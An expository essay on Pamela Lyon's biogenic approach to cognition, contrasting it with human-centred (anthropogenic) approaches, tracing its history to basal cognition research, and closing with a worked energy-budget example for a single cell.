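# The biogenic approach to cognition: defining mind from the conditions of life rather than from human thought

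## Two starting points for the study of mind

The biogenic approach to cognition starts with what living things must do to stay alive and works towards the human mind from there. Pamela Lyon, an Australian researcher, named it in the early 2000s. She contrasted it with the more familiar approach, which she named anthropogenic, that starts with the human mind and looks for similarities elsewhere. The word "cognition" is used loosely. In their 2007 chapter *The Human Stain*, Lyon and Keijzer take it to mean roughly whatever goes on in people and other organisms when they get to know their world. Most researchers would include perceiving, remembering, learning and deciding, but they agree much less about which creatures have cognition.

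The bacterium *Escherichia coli*, which swims towards sugar, shows how the two procedures differ. It senses the chemicals around it, compares them with what it sensed a moment earlier, and adjusts its swimming accordingly. Lyon and Cheng (2023), in *Basal cognition*, point out that this comparison requires at least a short-term memory.

A researcher who starts from the human case begins with a list of capacities, such as believing, planning and forming concepts, and asks whether this bacterium has any of them. In the narrow, human sense set out in *The cognitive cell* (Lyon 2015), a memory is information separated in time and place from the stimulus that produced it, as when someone recalls last year's holiday. The bacterium's trace of a moment ago fits this definition poorly. The same researcher may ask whether the bacterium represents the sugar. A representation is an internal state that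 stands for something else, accurately or inaccurately. For example, the belief that there is milk in the fridge stands for the milk, and is false if someone has finished it. The philosopher Fred Adams, whose 2018 critique Sims examines at length in *A Continuum of Intentionality*, holds that cognition requires representations with conceptual content. He therefore classes bacterial behaviour as a hardwired response to sensory information.

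A researcher who starts from biology begins with a bacterium that has to take in matter and energy while its surroundings keep changing, and asks how it finds its way to better places and what mechanisms inside the cell make this possible. Lyon gives both a narrow and a broad sense of "memory", and the broad one applies here: the retention of information for any length of time above zero. The bacterium plainly has memory in this sense. The researcher still has to find out what the memory does for the cell, how the cell's chemistry produces it, and whether other organisms have similar mechanisms.

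The two researchers could accept all of each other's measurements. They might even agree that what they measured counts as cognition, since someone who starts from the human case can decide that it is similar enough to human thought.

### What the names mean

Lyon calls a tradition of research on cognition anthropogenic if it "takes the human case as its starting point", and biogenic if it "starts with the principles of biology". Matsui and Hata (2025) quote these definitions from her 2006 article in *On the significance of biogenic approach in comparative cognition*. In *The biogenic approach to cognition*, Lyon (2006) writes that the anthropogenic researcher assumes human cognition as the paradigm and works "down" to a more general concept, while the biogenic researcher works "up" towards human beings and treats psychological questions "as if they were biological questions".

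Lyon and Keijzer explain the reasoning behind each choice. People who start with humans believe that the features of human cognition are the most plausible guide to cognition in general, and possibly the only one, because humans are the one example everybody agrees on. People who start with biology reason that cognition, whatever else it may be, is a biological process with a biological function, so the principles by which organisms organise themselves should be a more productive guide.

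The words "anthropogenic" and "biogenic" come from the Greek *anthropos* (human), *bios* (life) and *genesis* (birth or origin). Lyon credits Jon Opie with suggesting that she coin a pair of terms and her husband, Richard Bradshaw, with finding them. Both words already had other uses, which can mislead. Climate scientists call warming anthropogenic when human activity causes it, and geologists call limestone biogenic because its material once formed part of living organisms. In the study of cognition, "-genic" refers to where an inquiry begins. An anthropogenic theory of memory starts from human memory, whatever creature the theory is about.

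### A choice of method

Lyon and Keijzer insist that the distinction concerns method. They call it "a strategic calculation, not an ontological preference or belief" (ontology is the question of what exists). A researcher's choice of starting point may reflect a belief about what exists, but it need not. Someone who starts from the human mind may think that only humans have minds, or may be a panpsychist, who thinks that mind pervades nature. Starting from biology also doesn't settle how far cognition extends, which Lyon and Keijzer treat as an open empirical question. Cognition might resemble respiration, which every organism needs to survive, or song learning in birds, a more limited trait that benefits only the lineages that have it.

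In practice, method and belief are harder to separate. Sims describes the anthropogenic approach as two claims, that human cognition is the most fruitful place to start and that distinctively human capacities are the standard for what counts as cognitive. Only the first is a choice of starting point, while the second determines in advance what an inquiry can find. A researcher could accept either claim without the other. Similarly, Lyon and Cheng now hold that all life engages in cognition, but this is a substantial claim about the world, and a biogenic researcher can reject it.

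Since the two approaches are methods, a science can use both. Lyon (2006, quoted in Sims) wrote that both are "necessary for a complete picture", because an account of cognition as a natural phenomenon still has to explain human psychological experience. Lyon and Opie (2007) repeated the point in a conference abstract. Biogenic researchers still treat humans as an important source of data, and a privileged one for questions about human cognition, but no longer as the benchmark for other organisms.

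Research on New Caledonian crows has used both starting points. These birds make stick-like tools to pull insects out of decaying wood, and get nearly half of their food this way. As Matsui and Hata describe it, some researchers started from this habit and asked what a bird with a rigid beak needs to use such a tool. The answers included a wide field of binocular vision and an unusually straight beak, which help the crow hold the tool steady and control its tip. Other studies started from human psychology, with researchers asking whether crows have a naive physics, or can infer that a hidden agent caused something to happen. Some scientists worked on both kinds of study.

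Research that starts from biology can still use concepts that came from the study of people. Matsui and Hata give the example of Alan Kamil and Alan Bond's work on jays, which hunt moths camouflaged against tree bark. Kamil and Bond began with the hunting and explained the jays' growing success by selective attention, a concept from human cognitive psychology.

### Three distinctions it resembles

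The contrast between anthropogenic and biogenic starting points is most likely to be confused with the one between anthropocentric thinking, which treats humans as the measure or the main concern, and thinking that does not. The words are so similar that even sympathetic writers mix them up. *Cognition as Morphological/Morphogenetic Embodied Computation In Vivo*, for instance, describes Lyon's early research as part of a move from an "anthropocentric to a biocentric view". But a researcher's starting point can differ from their main interest. Someone may start from human memory because it is the kind we know best, while holding no view about human importance and fully expecting the human version to prove atypical. A biogenic researcher may study bacteria chiefly to understand people, and Lyon and Keijzer themselves remark that human traits are usually what interest us most. Anthropomorphism,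 the habit of attributing human experiences to animals, is a separate matter. Matsui and Hata argue that a careful anthropogenic researcher avoids it by defining a term such as "fear" through what the animal observably does, though they admit that in practice the extra human meaning tends to return.

Lyon's distinction between biogenic and anthropogenic approaches differs from the one psychologists draw between biological and psychological approaches. For psychologists, a psychological approach looks at how a whole subject behaves and what it wants, while a biological approach looks at the underlying physiology. Cognitive neuroscience is often both biological and anthropogenic, because it takes a concept from human psychology and searches for the brain activity that goes with it. Jean Piaget's studies of how children's thinking develops were psychological, but Lyon counts them as biogenic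 because Piaget treated development as a process of adaptation and drew his questions from that idea.

The biogenic approach is more closely related to embodied cognition, a family of views on which the body and its interactions with its surroundings play a central part in thinking. Embodied cognition developed in opposition to cognitivism, the view that cognition is computation over internal symbols or representations. On the cognitivist view, a mind takes in information, encodes it in symbols, transforms the symbols according to rules, and produces behaviour. What the symbols are made of matters little, so the same account could in principle cover a brain and a digital computer. Every approach that starts from organisms conflicts to some degree with the idea that the material matters little. *Counting with Cilia* accordingly calls basal cognition, the research programme that grew out of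 the biogenic approach, an "intellectual descendant" of the embodied tradition.

Lyon warned in 2006 that adopting an embodied view of cognition is not the same as adopting a biogenic one, a point Matsui and Hata cite. They observe that many embodied studies stay close to the anthropogenic approach, because they examine how posture, movement or surroundings affect the cognitive processes that human psychology already recognises. They find theories closer to the biogenic approach when these drop representations and treat cognition as the way an organism maintains itself through its exchanges with the environment.

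### From Aristotle to basal cognition

Both starting points are much older than their names. Lyon and Keijzer trace the biogenic one to Aristotle, who complains at the opening of *De Anima* that earlier investigators had considered only the human case. His subject there, *psuche*, has no English equivalent, since it explains both why a creature is alive and why it has a mind. He explained it by form, the functional organisation that keeps a living thing the same thing while its matter changes. But he also believed in an immortal active intellect, the source of philosophical reason, which fits badly with the rest of his account.

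Advocates of the biogenic approach treat René Descartes as the model of the opposite approach, which starts from the human mind. Writing in 1641, he investigated the mind by introspection and concluded that only humans think and that thinking depends on a substance no other living being has.

The contrast reappeared when psychology became a science in the nineteenth century. Wilhelm Wundt took immediate human experience as the subject of psychology. He asked people to report changes they noticed in the brightness of a light or the loudness of a sound, and he neither ran nor sponsored experiments on animals. Some of the regularities he found also hold for other species, so starting from humans did not prevent general results. William James relied on introspection too, as in his classic description of the effort it takes to get out of bed on a cold morning. But in 1890 he based his criterion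 for the presence of mind on observations of animals. His criterion, which does not include consciousness, is that a creature has a mind if it pursues future ends and chooses means to reach them.

By then some scientists were already looking for minds in microscopic organisms. Alfred Binet, later famous for the intelligence test, published a book on the psychic life of micro-organisms in 1889. *Towards the Idea of Molecular Brains* describes how he divided this life into sensitivity, how the organism feels the outside world act on it, and motricity, how the organism acts on the world in return. Early in the new century Herbert Spencer Jennings argued that we could learn much about the behaviour of higher animals, including humans, from that of the "lower animals", chiefly the single-celled *Paramecium* but also bacteria. Margaret Washburn's *The Animal Mind*, which Lyon identifies as the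 first American textbook of comparative psychology, appeared in 1908 and begins with the amoeba.

This work then dropped out of psychology. Lyon and Cheng blame the limits of imaging technology and behaviourism, the school that restricted psychology to observable behaviour and the conditions that produce it. When cognition became respectable again in the second half of the twentieth century, researchers modelled it on the computer and gave biology only a marginal role. Systematic research on how bacteria use chemicals to steer began in the late 1960s and led to a series of basic discoveries in the 1970s, but hardly anyone in the new cognitive science noticed. In 1980 the biochemist Daniel Koshland proposed bacteria as a model for studying behaviour, and even neurons, but his proposal received little more attention.

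By then an alternative had come from within early computing. In 1970 the Chilean neurobiologist Humberto Maturana wrote "Biology of cognition", a report for the Biological Computer Laboratory at the University of Illinois. It argued that living systems are cognitive systems. With his student Francisco Varela, Maturana then developed the idea of autopoiesis, the continual process by which an organism produces its own components and boundary. Such ideas stayed at the fringe until cognitivism began to lose influence in the mid-1980s. In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published "Intelligence without representation". It argued that most of evolutionary time had gone into developing the ability to move around and sense the world well enough to survive, and that problem solving was fairly simple once that ability was in place. Because Brooks was a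 leading figure in artificial intelligence, the field could not easily ignore him.

Lyon used her distinction after this shift, in a 2004 conference paper, *Anthropogenic and biogenic approaches to cognition*, and developed it in a 2006 article and in her doctoral thesis of the same year, *The agent in the organism*. She and Fred Keijzer organised a workshop at the Konrad Lorenz Institute in Klosterneuburg, Austria, from 14 to 17 June 2018. The title in the institute's booklet, *The Ground Floor of Cognition* (2018), included the phrase "From Microbes to Plants and Animals". The workshop was meant to find out whether scientists and philosophers from scattered fields had enough in common for a research programme. The phrase "basal cognition" appeared on one of Lyon's slides at the end of the meeting. The biologist Michael Levin used it in print in 2019, and in March 2021 it became the title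 of a double theme issue of the *Philosophical Transactions of the Royal Society B*.

In *Reframing cognition*, their introduction to that issue, Lyon, Keijzer and colleagues (2021) proposed that the cognitive sciences should study their subject as the rest of the life sciences do. "Basal" refers to the organisms under study, those on the lower branches of the evolutionary tree, and not to a lower grade of thinking. Lyon and Cheng describe basal cognition as "a method, not a kind of cognition". The researcher finds the simplest available instance of a capacity such as memory, extracts whatever principles it yields, and tests them on more complex organisms.

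The programme is still small. In late 2023 Lyon and Cheng counted 43 articles using the phrase in the medical database PubMed and more than a hundred in Google Scholar. Fábregas-Tejeda and Sims (2025), in *On the prospects of basal cognition research becoming fully evolutionary*, report a fair amount of scepticism among philosophers and biologists, some of whom doubt that "learning" in a creature without neurons is anything like the learning that cognitive scientists study. They predict that looking for cognitive capacities across neural and non-neural species will become a standard part of comparative research, much as the search for shared developmental genes did in biology, but without the paradigm shift that some of the programme's advocates expect.

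## The charge that cognitive science takes the human mind as its model

Supporters of cognitivism, the strict doctrine that cognition works by applying rules to symbols, offered it as a theory of minds in general, whatever they are made of. Lyon and Keijzer argue that it took human thinking as its model from the start. Their criticism doesn't extend to the looser habit of saying that organisms process information.

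The title of Lyon and Keijzer's chapter, *The Human Stain*, refers to the dyes that biologists use to make parts of a sample visible. The violet Gram stain revolutionised the study of bacteria, but it also persuaded biologists that bacteria fall into two major natural groups, those that hold the dye and those that do not. The difference turned out to lie in the cell wall, and bacteria in the two groups exchange genes with each other. Lyon and Keijzer think that researchers who look for human features similarly see those features very clearly but overlook processes that may matter more.

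Critics make four claims to support the charge that cognitive science takes the human mind as its model. The first is that no other life science measures a function against a single species. The second is that the founders of cognitivism took their main tools from human activities. The third is that introspection leads researchers into error. The fourth is that, as a result, researchers in the field cannot say what they are studying.

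### One species as the benchmark

Biologists made their great advances in human genetics, development and disease by experimenting on simpler organisms, such as bacteria, yeast, nematode worms, fruit flies and mice. Cognitive psychologists started with human intelligence, one of the most complicated cases. Lyon and Keijzer want psychologists to treat cognition as biologists treat respiration or circulation. The hearts of a leech and a human evolved separately and look very different, but both pump blood that carries nutrients and removes waste. A physiologist who defined circulation by the four chambers of the human heart would have to conclude that leeches have no circulation.

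The charge is somewhat overstated as a claim about which animals psychologists have studied. The behaviourists worked largely with rats and pigeons, and some psychologists went on studying animals after cognitivism became dominant. The charge holds up better as a claim about standards, since a researcher can experiment on rats and still judge the results by how closely they resemble human memory.

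The comparison with respiration, which every organism has to carry out, also depends on cognition being equally widespread. If it is, one species makes a poor benchmark. But Lyon and Keijzer also leave open the possibility that cognition is more like song learning in birds, in which case it makes sense to begin with the species that have it. Either starting point therefore rests partly on a guess about how common cognition is.

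### Tools modelled on human activities

In 1936 Alan Turing described an imaginary machine that turns an input into an output by following a fixed procedure. He meant it to capture what people do when they calculate. Computers were then people, employed around the world to work through long calculations by set rules. Inspired by Turing, Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts modelled neurons as logic gates, and McCulloch at first thought of the symbols passing through them as parts of sentences. Early reasoning programs such as Logic Theorist followed rules that their designers believed people use. Programmers tested their systems on tasks such as translating, understanding a story and ordering food in a restaurant. In the Turing Test, a machine counts as intelligent if it can pass for a person in an electronic conversation.

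Lyon and Keijzer find the same pattern elsewhere. Claude Shannon, an engineer at Bell Laboratories, devised information theory to measure how efficiently telephone and radio systems carry signals. Noam Chomsky proposed that children learn language so quickly because an innate faculty supplies the grammar, and Jerry Fodor extended the idea by proposing that thinking itself takes place in a "language of thought". Philosophers treated intentionality, the capacity to be directed at things, as the distinguishing feature of the mind, and many analysed it through beliefs and desires. Daniel Dennett suggested that we can often predict what a system will do by treating it as a rational agent and working out what it ought to believe and want. Others applied this to thermostats and simple organisms, and then argued over whether these had intentionality of their own. Lyon and Keijzer think such concepts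 are unproblematic only when applied to people.

The history is sound, but it proves less than Lyon and Keijzer want. A tool's origin does not determine what it can be used for, and philosophers call the assumption that it does the genetic fallacy. Lyon and Keijzer concede as much about Shannon's theory, whose vocabulary biologists now use everywhere. They object that the theory leaves out meaning, which matters most to an organism. That may be a good objection, but the theory's human origin cannot explain the omission, because human communication is full of meaning. Shannon could ignore meaning because an engineer can transmit a message without understanding it. Turing's machine was inspired by human clerks, but mathematicians use it to define what any step-by-step procedure can compute. Kamil and Bond successfully applied selective attention, a concept from human psychology, to jays.

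The history better supports a narrower charge about which problems researchers chose. Testing programs on stories and restaurants does not reveal how hard it is to cross a cluttered room. In his 1991 article, Brooks also complained that artificial intelligence researchers had split their subject into areas such as vision and language, then judged progress in each by the tasks that humans do. Lyon and Keijzer make a similar point about what Keijzer calls basic behaviour, which people share with apes and insects, such as moving over natural surfaces and using the senses to start, guide and stop an action. Cognitivists neglected it, and here the human origin of their tools does help to explain why. Lyon and Keijzer also thought in 2007 that the Turing machine and the Turing Test were proving a dead end for artificial intelligence, a judgement that is very hard to defend after the language models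 of the 2020s.

### What introspection does to a theory

Lyon and Keijzer blame two long-standing problems on studying the mind by introspection. The first is dualism, the view that mind and matter are different kinds of thing. Studies suggest that children already distinguish the two fairly firmly by the age of three, so someone who begins from ordinary human experience will find dualism natural and will need persuading out of it. The second is the homunculus, the little man in the head who inspects the mind's representations and decides what to do. To a person introspecting, thoughts and perceptions seem to come together in one place for one observer, but neurobiologists have found no such place in the brain.

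Descartes is useful evidence because he studied the human mind by introspection but explained perception, memory and movement in animals through physiology. Lyon and Keijzer think introspection commonly produces a homunculus, and Descartes's physiological account does not require one.

This counts against introspection, but a researcher can start with humans and hardly use it. A psychologist can study memory by counting how many words people recall from a list, without asking what remembering feels like. Many cognitivists were convinced materialists who valued the computer because it showed how a physical thing could reason. Their standard reply to the homunculus objection is to divide the little man into a team of simpler ones, and to keep dividing until a mechanism could do each one's job. Starting from biology doesn't guarantee a materialist view of the mind either, since Aristotle started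 there and still held that the intellect is immortal.

Lyon and Cheng extend the suspicion to the idea of representation, which they trace to people's inner experience of memory and language. Here too, we can't tell from the idea's origin whether it is correct.

### A science without an agreed subject

In *The biogenic approach to cognition*, Lyon complained of a mountain of data and no way to make sense of it. She and Keijzer blame this on starting from the human mind. After 150 years of scientific psychology, they write, researchers still cannot agree which creatures have cognition. Even apes are in dispute, and in 1992 J. S. Kennedy, a former professor of animal behaviour, urged scientists to stop assuming that animals have minds. By comparison, Lyon and Keijzer write, physicists took about as long to get from the proposal that the earth goes round the sun to Newton's laws of motion and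 gravitation, without computers or large research teams.

The disagreement is real, but better definitions may not have prevented it. Newton described how gravity behaves and declined to guess what it was. Geneticists mapped genes for decades before anyone knew what genes were made of, and biologists still argue about how to define a gene, a species and life. By Lyon and Keijzer's own account, bacteriologists made great progress with the Gram stain while misinterpreting its results.

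The better part of the comparison is that biologists did have simple organisms to work on. Lyon and Cheng recommend starting with the simplest available instance of a capacity, which requires only enough of a definition to recognise an instance. Biogenic researchers have not agreed on a definition of cognition themselves. Some equate it with life, while others, including Lyon and Keijzer in 2007, look for its minimal form in the coordination of sensing and movement.

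### The case for starting with humans

Lyon and Keijzer themselves give a fair account of the opposing case. It rests on the point that humans are the one undisputed example of cognition, and on the origin of our words for it. People invented "memory" and "perception" to make sense of their own experience. A biologist who says that a bacterium remembers has noticed a likeness to something people do, and without the human case would have had little reason to describe the bacterium's chemistry as memory.

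A biogenic researcher can accept the argument from words as an explanation of how the inquiry starts, but it does not show that human features mark the limits of the subject. If Turing's machine can describe more than human calculation, the word "memory" can apply to more than human remembering. Neither side can therefore use a concept's human origin to show that it is limited to humans.

The argument from the undisputed example is better, but it runs into difficulty over what makes humans an example of cognition. People are conscious, speak, imagine absent things and work out what others are thinking. Researchers who take the human mind as their model disagree about which of these is crucial. They cannot distinguish what is essential to cognition from what merely accompanies it in our species by studying humans alone. They also need to study other organisms, which they have a long record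 of misjudging.

### Lamarck's rule about nervous systems

Early in the nineteenth century, the French naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck made it a rule not to ascribe a mental function to any organism whose nervous system is too simple for it. Lyon and Cheng believe that this rule still dominates the field. It is a sensible caution for animals with brains, since brain damage impairs particular abilities. But it rules out mental functions in plants and bacteria before anyone has done an experiment. The resulting bias favors all animals with sufficiently complex nervous systems, which can include bees as well as humans.

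Researchers who look only at the brain can misunderstand even our close relatives. Young marmosets, which are small monkeys, babble before they produce adult social calls. Matsui and Hata cite a 2018 study by Zhang and Ghazanfar, who traced this change to the growth of the lungs and found the same rhythm-generating mechanism at work before and after. A psychologist used to human development would probably have looked for the cause in the maturing brain.

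In *The Principle of Dynamic Holism*, Sims (2023) warns that researchers who require human-like capacities will let unfamiliar kinds of cognition slip through a "human-shaped net". He finds that researchers studying organisms without neurons can make a related mistake when they choose stimuli without considering how the organism lives. The single-celled *Stentor roeselii* goes through a series of avoidance movements when experimenters bombard it with carmine powder or plastic beads. It encounters neither in its freshwater habitat, so the experiments don't show what the behaviour is for.

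### The wasp that could not stop

For decades cognitive scientists supported their low opinion of insects with a story about the digger wasp *Sphex*. The female paralyses a cricket, drags it to her burrow, leaves it at the entrance while she goes inside, then comes out and pulls it in. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, she brings it back to the entrance and goes in again. In the story she does this forty times and never pulls the cricket straight in. Douglas Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for such routines, which he called "totally opposite to what we feel we are all about". Dennett used the story repeatedly over thirty years.

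In *The Sphex story*, Keijzer (2013) traced the anecdote to its source. The French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre reported the forty repetitions in 1879, but in the same essay he reported that wasps of the same species in another colony saw through the trick after a few trials. The American entomologists George and Elizabeth Peckham then tested a related wasp, which gave up the routine after four to seven repetitions. The version that cognitive scientists know comes from a 1963 book by Dean Wooldridge, an aerospace engineer. He seems to have taken it from a popular work by H. G. Wells, Julian Huxley and G. P. Wells, but he left out the Peckhams' result, which follows in the same paragraph of that work.

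Jane Brockmann published the most thorough version of the test in 1985. She moved the prey of 31 wasps to up to fifteen positions, two to eight centimetres from the burrow. Twelve wasps went back inside every time. Ten broke the routine and pulled the prey in, five gave up looking for it, and four did not finish for other reasons. She thought the repeated visits were probably useful, because prey can easily get stuck in the nest when a wasp pulls it in backwards.

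Gerard Baerends had earlier got up to twenty repetitions from a related species. He also found that this wasp looks after several nests at once. She checks the larva and its remaining food in each nest, and adjusts what she brings for the rest of that day and even the next.

Keijzer helped to found basal cognition research, so he has a stake in showing that wasps are intelligent, and more than a third of Brockmann's wasps never stopped repeating the routine. But Brockmann's results are enough to refute the claim that every *Sphex* behaves like this, and a single behaviour at the burrow was always thin evidence about insects in general. Keijzer suggests that the story lasted because it suited opposite camps, neither of which had much reason to check it. Fabre, who rejected evolution, used it to separate instinct from human reason, and Wooldridge and Dennett used it to suggest that human intelligence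 is mechanical too.

### Morgan's Canon and the idealised human

Comparative psychologists have a famous rule against overestimating animals' minds. The British psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan wrote in 1894 that we should not explain an action by a higher mental faculty if a lower one will do. His dog could open a gate by lifting the latch with its head. The dog had learned this from the result of first lifting the latch by accident, although it looked like insight.

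Morgan's Canon is hard to place in a history of human-centred bias. In *Morgan's Quaker gun and the species of belief*, Curry argues that readers have often mistaken it for a general condemnation of mental explanations. Most people now treat it as a rule in favour of simplicity, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, though Morgan himself warned that a simple explanation need not be true. Considerations of simplicity can also conflict. Crediting chimpanzees with human-like causal learning adds a mental process, but it may require fewer evolutionary changes because they are so closely related to us. Many philosophers would weaken or drop the Canon, but Clatterbuck and Sober (2025) defend Morgan's original argument for it in *Lloyd Morgan's Good Argument for his Canon*.

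Morgan's Canon protects only against crediting animals with too much. In *Morgan's Canon, Meet Hume's Dictum*, Buckner describes the opposite error, which he calls anthropofabulation. A researcher makes this error by taking a vague psychological term, setting the standard for it at the human level, and then exaggerating what humans usually do.

His main example is theory of mind, the ability to represent what others see, want or believe. Chimpanzees respond appropriately to what others can see when they are competing, but largely fail to when they are supposed to cooperate. Some researchers count this as a form of theory of mind, but Derek Penn and Daniel Povinelli disagree because they require an animal to reason about mental states across very different situations. Yet Povinelli has conceded that people do without this ability in most of their everyday dealings with one another, so his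 standard would exclude much of human social life.

Buckner finds a similar inflation in debates about memory for past events. Sceptics require a conscious replay of the experience, although people largely reconstruct their memories and can sincerely report remembering things that never happened. Experiments also often test humans and apes under unequal conditions. Buckner cites a review by Christophe Boesch, who found that researchers typically compared captive chimpanzees with free-ranging humans, and tested the humans with members of their own species but the apes with members of another.

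Buckner takes his remedy from David Hume, who held that a hypothesis about a mental operation common to people and animals must apply to both. On his reading, if we doubt that a chimpanzee's success shows theory of mind, we should examine a child's success just as sceptically. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* makes the same complaint about critics who compare neural networks with an inflated idea of human competence.

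Buckner's argument only partly supports Lyon and Keijzer. He agrees that a human standard can distort research, but he would keep the concept of theory of mind and apply it more fairly. He also allows that an ordinary human standard may be defensible for terms that began in human psychology. If he is right, researchers can correct much of the bias while still starting from the human mind.

### How comparative psychologists use the distinction

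Few comparative psychologists classify their own work in Lyon's terms, but Matsui and Hata applied them to the field in 2025 and concluded that it leans towards the anthropogenic side. They support this with examples rather than a count. On their account, the anthropogenic researcher typically asks whether a species has a certain ability, whether a more mundane explanation would suffice, and how the ability compares with ours. The biogenic researcher asks how an animal regulates its interactions with its surroundings, what these activities mean for the animal, and what information and what kind of body make them possible.

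The mirror test shows how the first set of questions can go wrong. An experimenter puts a mark where an animal can see it only in a mirror, and treats touching the mark as a sign of self-recognition. But an animal may fail because it cannot easily reach the spot, seldom touches its own body, or does not care about the mark. Matsui and Hata doubt that the test picks out the same capacity in different species. They expect fewer such problems when the inquiry begins with something the animal already does. They also expect this approach to widen the field to include learning in jellyfish and the signals of electric fish, which humans cannot perceive.

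They are less convincing when they say that the biogenic approach makes cognition a natural fact that can be observed without interpretation. Elsewhere in the article they ask researchers to judge whether a regulatory process deserves to be called cognitive, and that judgement is an interpretation. They admit that the approach is less systematic than its rival and has so far produced few testable hypotheses, with the conditions under which tool use evolves as one exception. They would keep the human starting point for research on human evolution and for some biomedical work.

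Matsui and Hata also repeat William James's warning about relying too heavily on the continuity between species. Biogenic researchers tend to treat cognition as a matter of degree, so they must explain what varies. Matsui and Hata ask, for example, what it would mean for an animal to be half self-aware.

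## Why staying alive requires information

Lyon argues that the physical conditions of life require organisms to do something like cognition. An organism has to adjust to its surroundings to stay alive. To adjust well, it needs information, and usually also memory and some way of rating what it meets as good or bad.

### Staying away from equilibrium

A cup of coffee cools to the temperature of the room and then changes very little. It is then close to thermodynamic equilibrium, the state in which no differences of temperature, pressure or concentration remain to drive further change. A living cell depends on such differences, such as the difference in salt concentration across its membrane, and is dead once they are gone.

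Very few arrangements of matter are alive. Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, cite an estimate that only about one in 2 to the power of 46 million possible arrangements of an *E. coli* bacterium's atoms makes a living cell. Randomly rearranging a living cell's atoms would therefore almost certainly kill it.

Physicists measure this kind of disorder as entropy, and by the second law of thermodynamics the entropy of an isolated system does not fall. Organisms can stay ordered without breaking this law because they are not isolated. They take in matter and energy in an ordered form, use them to do chemical work, and give off heat and waste. People commonly credit Erwin Schrödinger, who published *What is Life* in 1944, with noticing how peculiar organisms seem in light of classical thermodynamics. In *The biogenic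 approach to cognition*, Lyon points out that the biologist Ludwig von Bertalanffy had already proposed the idea of a thermodynamically open system in 1940.

An organism also has to keep its internal conditions, such as body temperature and blood acidity, within a range where its chemistry works. Biologists call this homeostasis. They often describe the result as an equilibrium, a term Lyon finds unfortunate because an organism at thermodynamic equilibrium is dead. A person in a cold room, for example, stays at about 37°C only by burning fuel.

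### Organisms that produce themselves

A hurricane also keeps its shape by drawing on a flow of energy, from warm ocean to cold air. *Organizational Principles of Biological Systems* distinguishes living things from such systems by their organisational closure, which many writers call operational closure. *Reconceiving representation-hungry cognition* explains that each process in an organism helps make the others possible and depends on them. In a cell, for instance, enzymes make the materials of the membrane, and the membrane keeps the enzymes from drifting apart.

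Maturana and Varela's idea of autopoiesis describes the same loop as a process of production. *Cognition from life* defines an autopoietic system as one whose components continually regenerate the network that produces them and make the system a distinct unit in its surroundings. The system is closed only in this circular dependence, and it remains open to matter and energy. According to *Irruption Theory*, an organism that was completely open to its surroundings would dissolve, and one that sealed itself off would starve. It therefore has to control what crosses its boundary.

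Followers of Maturana draw a stronger conclusion from closure. They hold that the surroundings only trigger changes in an organism, and that the organism's own structure determines what those changes are. Lyon has "niggling doubts" about this. When a shark eats a fish, the fish dies because its self-production stops, but the shark seems to be more than a trigger.

The argument about cognition requires closure but not the stronger conclusion. Closure matters because it makes events good or bad for an organism. A cell has to keep rebuilding itself, so some events help it continue and others threaten it, whereas nothing is good or bad for a cup of coffee.

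### What an organism needs in order to adjust

An organism's surroundings vary, some by the second and some by the season. If food arrived at a steady rate and nothing else changed, the organism could perhaps manage with a fixed routine. Lyon and Keijzer call an organism's response adaptive behaviour when it alters the organism's internal structure or its relation to its surroundings in order to persist, grow, thrive or reproduce. By this definition, a bacterium can behave adaptively by making a new enzyme as well as by swimming away.

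They then define a state of affairs as conveying information for an organism if it prompts adaptive behaviour. On this definition, most of an organism's surroundings carry no information for it, because the organism can do nothing useful in response to them. Unlike Shannon's theory, the definition takes into account relevance to the organism.

Organisms can also use weak signals to find rich sources of energy at a distance. Lyon takes this point from Barham, who observed that an organism carries its own supply of energy, in the molecule ATP, and so does not depend from moment to moment on its surroundings. The smell of food, for example, provides almost no energy, but an animal that follows it may get a meal.

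Lyon and Keijzer next argue that an organism needs memory, because to tell one state of affairs from another it must compare what is happening now with what happened earlier. This claim is too general. A person shivers when body temperature falls below a certain level, which requires a fixed standard but no record of an earlier temperature. An organism does need memory to detect change, as a swimming bacterium does when it senses whether conditions are improving. Someone might call the fixed standard a kind of memory that the species acquired through evolution, but the individual did not store it.

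The last ingredient is valence, the value that a situation has for an organism in its present state. Detecting sugar helps a cell only if the cell also tends to approach it, and how strongly it should do so depends on how much sugar it needs. Lyon and Keijzer describe the organism as treating a state of affairs as attractive, aversive or neutral, based on its evolutionary history, past interactions and current needs. *Irruption Theory* presents the enactive view, which ties mind to an organism's self-maintenance. On this view, value is an aspect of how the whole organism makes sense of its situation, so no separate part is needed to assign it.

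Organisms must often act before the outcome is clear. Some starving bacteria turn into spores, which can stay dormant indefinitely until conditions improve. Making a spore takes a lot of energy, and in some cases the cell cannot reverse the process once it is partway through, so it may commit to it just before food returns. Human eating also requires prediction, because metabolism responds slowly to a meal. A person who stopped eating only when the body's internal state had caught up would eat far too much.

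### An energy budget for one cell

Information can decide whether a cell survives. For example, a hypothetical cell burns 1 unit of energy an hour. Half of all places yield 1.5 units an hour and half yield none, and they change too often for the cell to settle in a good one. If the cell moves blindly, it takes in an average of 0.75 units an hour, so its reserves shrink by 0.25 units an hour. A reserve of 10 units lasts about 40 hours.

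Suppose the cell can now detect a chemical cue that lets it find a rich place 80% of the time. Detecting the cue uses 0.1 units an hour. The cell takes in 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2 units an hour and uses 1.1, so it gains 0.1.

| What the cell does | Time in rich places | Energy in per hour | Energy out per hour | Net | What happens to a store of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves blindly | 50% | 0.75 | 1.0 | −0.25 | Lasts about 40 hours |
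| Follows the cue | 80% | 1.2 | 1.1 | +0.1 | Grows |
| Moves away from the cue | 20% | 0.3 | 1.1 | −0.8 | Lasts about 12.5 hours |

The cell in the bottom row detects the same cue as the successful cell, but it has the wrong valence and would live longer if it detected nothing. Kolchinsky and Wolpert describe a possible real case, a mutant bacterium that senses where the food is and swims away from it.

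A cue also has to be reliable enough to make up for the energy the cell uses to detect it. The cell breaks even when it spends about 73% of its time in rich places, since 1.1 ÷ 1.5 is roughly 0.73. At 70%, its store would still run out after about 200 hours. At 80%, a run of bad luck could still kill it, but the chance that it ever runs out is below 1% if every hour is an independent draw and the cell can save any surplus.

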